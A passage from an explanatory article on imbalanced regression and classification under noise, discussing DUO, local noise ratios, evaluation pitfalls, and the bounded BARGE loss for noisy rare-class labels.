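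DUO also uses the predicted variance to shape the network's features. It places a Gaussian with that variance around each example's true target and treats two examples as similar if their Gaussians overlap enough. For ages of 70 and 78, the overlap is 0.92 if both standard deviations are 10 and 0.14 if both are 2. Training pulls the features of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar ones apart. Uncertain examples therefore learn from examples with a wider range of targets.

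The tests involved predicting age from two collections of faces, depth in indoor photographs, and the activity of mutated versions of a virus's outer shell. The table shows the average error on targets from "few-shot" ranges, those with fewer than 20 training examples.

| Data | Squared error | Reweighting with LDS | Balanced MSE | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, IMDB-WIKI faces | 25.5 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 22.9 |
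| Age, AgeDB faces | 13.4 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Activity of virus shells | 7.37 | 4.36 | 7.28 | 4.11 |
| Depth in photographs | 1.44 | 1.33 | not tested | 1.35 |

DUO was the best of these methods only on the virus data, though it was close to the best on the others. When every narrow range of targets counted equally, it had the lowest error on all four datasets, but the gap was large only on the IMDB-WIKI faces (27.2 against 30.0 for Balanced MSE). Even the best methods were off by more than 22 years on the rare ages in that dataset. On AgeDB, the gains came with a rise in error on common ages, from 6.74 to 6.98.

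Most of DUO's improvement came from its two losses. Without the comparison of features, it still achieved 85% of its gain over squared error on IMDB-WIKI, 75% on AgeDB and 97% on the virus data. Balanced MSE was less consistent. It had the smallest few-shot error on AgeDB but barely improved on squared error for the virus data, where its assumption of constant noise may fit poorly.

### Noise or difficulty

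DUO fits σ² to the squared residuals, as other mean-variance losses do, so σ reflects both the noise and any signal the network hasn't learned. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* describes σ as a proxy for the prediction residual and uses it as a measure of difficulty. In its opening illustration, a clear photograph of a 35-year-old has a σ of about 2, a blurred one about 5, and a clear photograph of an 80-year-old about 10. The blur adds noise. If the clear photograph of the 80-year-old shows age just as well as the clear one of the 35-year-old, its larger σ comes from a lack of training data for people of that age, not from noise.

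Using σ as a weight makes sense if it measures difficulty, because training should focus on signal the network hasn't learned. It is harmful if σ measures noise. For the earlier pair of sensors, with error variances of 1 and 25, DUO's weights are 2 and 6 when w is 1. The weighted average of the two readings then has an error variance of 14.1, more than twice the 6.5 from equal weights. The same σ can't be used both to emphasize difficult data and to discount noisy data, and nothing in the loss distinguishes difficulty from noise.

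Overfitting can also make a rare example appear noise-free. If the network memorises the example, the residual and σ both shrink to zero, and the example therefore loses its extra weight. The few-shot errors in the table measure only the predicted mean, so they don't test the predicted variances. Testing those would require rare targets with a known noise level. The ground-truth benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues could supply them, although its tasks varied the training inputs and not the rarity of the targets.

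### Noise in the tails of real datasets

Rare targets are often noisy in practice. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, studied nine tasks that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors. They included air pollution, heart rate, the charge of a battery and the sideways speed of a racing car. For each training example they found the 20 nearest neighbours among the inputs and calculated

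r = (variance of the neighbours' targets)/(variance of all the targets).

A ratio near zero means that similar inputs have similar targets. At 1, the neighbours' targets differ as much as randomly chosen ones.

| Task | Imbalance ratio | Local noise ratio r |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed, Monterey track | 41.2 | about 0.05 in the middle, above 1 in both tails |
| PM10 air pollution | 12.9 | about 0.1 at low values, above 3.5 at the highest |
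| Chemical concentration | 12.1 | higher in the tails, but below 1 |
| Battery charge | 2.0 | below 0.02 throughout |

The imbalance ratio compares how densely the training targets fill the middle of their range with how densely they fill the tails, and it is 1 for an even distribution. Puetz and colleagues offer physical reasons for the noise. Pollution peaks depend on sporadic weather, a car near the limit of its grip can respond in several ways to the same controls, and many sensors are less accurate at extreme values. The researchers warn that giving rare examples more weight also amplifies the unreliable gradients from those examples.

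The ratio overestimates noise where inputs are sparse, because the 20 nearest neighbours are then further apart and their targets differ partly because of the signal. In the tank, the average pressure rises by 0.34 kilopascals per degree. If the true noise variance is 1 everywhere and the neighbours span 2°C, their targets have a variance of about 1.04. If they span 60°C, the variance is about 36, nearly all of it signal. A large r in the tails could therefore come from noise, sparse data or both.

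Puetz and colleagues compared ordinary training with six corrections for imbalance, using ten random starts for each. They averaged each method's error within equal-width ranges of the target, then across the ranges, and divided the result by the same measure for a model that always predicts the training median. LDS reduced this score from 0.69 to 0.48 on PM10. UVote, which trains several outputs and uses their predicted uncertainties to choose between them, reduced it from 0.25 to 0.09 on Monterey. No model can predict pure noise, so a good part of the error in the tails must have come from signal that ordinary training had not learned.

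### How noise confounds the comparison of methods

Noise and imbalance rise together across these tasks, so it is hard to tell which of them a successful method has corrected. The battery task had almost no local noise, so training should be able to reduce any error in its tails. But its targets were also nearly balanced, and LDS lowered its score only from 0.0229 to 0.0224, while the other corrections raised it. On another set of car-speed data, Targa '13, the imbalance ratio was 26, yet no correction beat ordinary training. Averaged over the nine tasks, UVote scored best at 0.173, compared with 0.216 for ordinary training and 0.200 for LDS. Two methods did worse than ordinary training.

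The balanced error also groups test examples by their observed targets, which include noise. At 120°C, where the tank's average reading is 134 and the standard deviation is 5, a reading of 144 occurs occasionally. A network that correctly predicts 134 is then off by 10. If readings above 140 are rare in the whole dataset, the balanced error gives this miss far more weight than the ordinary error does. A network that predicted 140 at 120°C would do better in the rarest range despite estimating the signal wrongly. An improvement on rare targets can therefore come from better learning or from predicting values that are too extreme, and only clean or repeated test measurements can distinguish the two.

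Errors in the tails also depend more on chance. In ordinary training, errors varied more between random starts in ranges with fewer examples, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95 for the number of examples and the spread of the errors. The best corrections lowered the average error but didn't remove this pattern. Many comparisons in this field rely on one run or a few, so a small advantage on rare targets may come from a lucky random start.

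### Wrong labels for rare classes

The same conflict is easier to quantify in classification. Suppose a rare class has 100 examples, all labeled correctly, and 2% of the 10,000 examples of a common class are mislabeled as the rare class. Then 200 of the 300 rare labels are wrong, even though only about 2% of all labels are errors.

Correcting for class frequency magnifies label noise. If the two classes never look alike and 2% of common examples are mislabeled as rare, an unweighted classifier learns to give common examples a 2% probability of the rare label, which matches the true noise. With 9,800 common labels and 300 rare ones, inverse-frequency weighting counts each rare label about 33 times as much as a common one. The odds of the rare class for a common example become about 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. The classifier still picks the right class, but its entropy rises from 0.10 to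 0.67 nats, so a 2% error rate looks like near-total ambiguity.

Conversely, methods for detecting wrong labels can mistake correctly labelled rare examples for mislabelled ones, because they often look for examples that the network finds hard to fit, and rare examples are also hard to fit. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) notes that mislabelled common examples can overwhelm the clean examples of a rare class. Some corrections for label noise need a noise matrix, which lists the probability of each wrong label for each true class. Penso knew of no method for estimating one from unbalanced data.

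One way to find wrong labels is to compare each example with its neighbours, as in the work on regression. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) calculates the share of an example's nearest neighbours that have a different label. It sets the number of neighbours to the square root of the number of examples with the same label, which in the example is about 17 for the rare class and 99 for the common one. With a fixed 200 neighbours, a correct rare example would have at least 100 neighbours from the common class, so its label would look wrong. With 17, all its neighbours can be correct rare examples, while almost all the neighbours of a mislabelled common example still have a different label. But if only four examples have a given label, each is compared with two neighbours, so the share can only be 0, one half or 1.

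### A bounded loss for rare classes

*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, J. et al., 2026) combines a correction for class frequency with a loss that limits the effect of doubtful labels. The method, BARGE, starts from logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training labels to that class's score during training but not during prediction. Ren and colleagues show that logit adjustment is the classification counterpart of Balanced MSE.

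BARGE then replaces cross-entropy with

1/β + Σₖ rₖ^(1+β) − ((1 + β)/β) r_y^β,

where rₖ is the adjusted probability of class k, y is the supplied label and β is 0.43 for ten classes. Like cross-entropy, this loss is lowest on average when the probabilities are correct. Unlike cross-entropy, it can't exceed 3.3. Suppose the network gives the supplied label a probability of 0.001 and another class nearly all the rest. Cross-entropy raises the label's score with a gradient of size 1.0, while this loss does so with a gradient of about 0.07. A label that the network confidently contradicts thus has about a fourteenth of the effect. BARGE also draws the features of each class together, giving doubtful examples less influence within their class but every class equal influence overall.

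Akhtar and colleagues tested the method on sets of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes. In each set, the most common class had about 100 times as many examples as the rarest. The researchers replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The balanced error is the average of the classes' error rates, and the share of wrong labels can be calculated from the class sizes.

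| Training labels replaced | Wrong labels in the rarest class | Cross-entropy | Inverse-frequency weights | Logit adjustment | BARGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 32.5% | 31.6% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| 20% | about 87% | 50.6% | 56.5% | 45.7% | 40.5% |
| 40% | about 95% | 61.2% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 55.7% |

Random label errors make the classes look more balanced than they are. The rarest class starts with 49 examples, and replacing 20% of the labels leaves it with about 39 correct labels and adds about 270 wrong ones. The ratio between the largest and smallest classes in the label counts falls from 101 to 13, so any method that relies on these counts corrects for the wrong imbalance. Inverse-frequency weighting was slightly better than plain cross-entropy with clean labels, clearly worse with 20% of the labels wrong, and slightly better again with 40% wrong, so the harm doesn't grow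 steadily with the noise.

Averaged over all three datasets and both noise levels, BARGE had a balanced error of 70.0%, compared with 72.3% for logit adjustment, the next-best method. BARGE had the lowest average error in all six settings, although some margins were smaller than the variation between its three runs. With clean labels, logit adjustment had the lowest error in seven of 12 settings and BARGE in four, so the bounded loss helps mainly when labels are wrong.

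BARGE relies on the network's own confidence to protect it from wrong labels, so, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, it offers no guarantee if all the labels of a rare class are unreliable. With 200 classes and 40% of the labels replaced, BARGE recognised only 0.06% of the examples from the rarest third of the classes. Every method tested failed completely on at least one class in that dataset. The researchers also chose settings using correctly labelled validation images, which someone without clean labels couldn't do. For CIFAR-10 they used 50 per class, more than the rarest class had for training. Real labelling mistakes also tend to confuse similar classes, such as breeds of dog, where the network's predictions are less likely to contradict the wrong label.

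Checking labels by hand is more efficient for a rare class because the errors are concentrated there. In the two-class example, checking the 300 examples with the rare label would find all 200 mistakes, while checking 300 examples chosen at random from the whole dataset would find about six.
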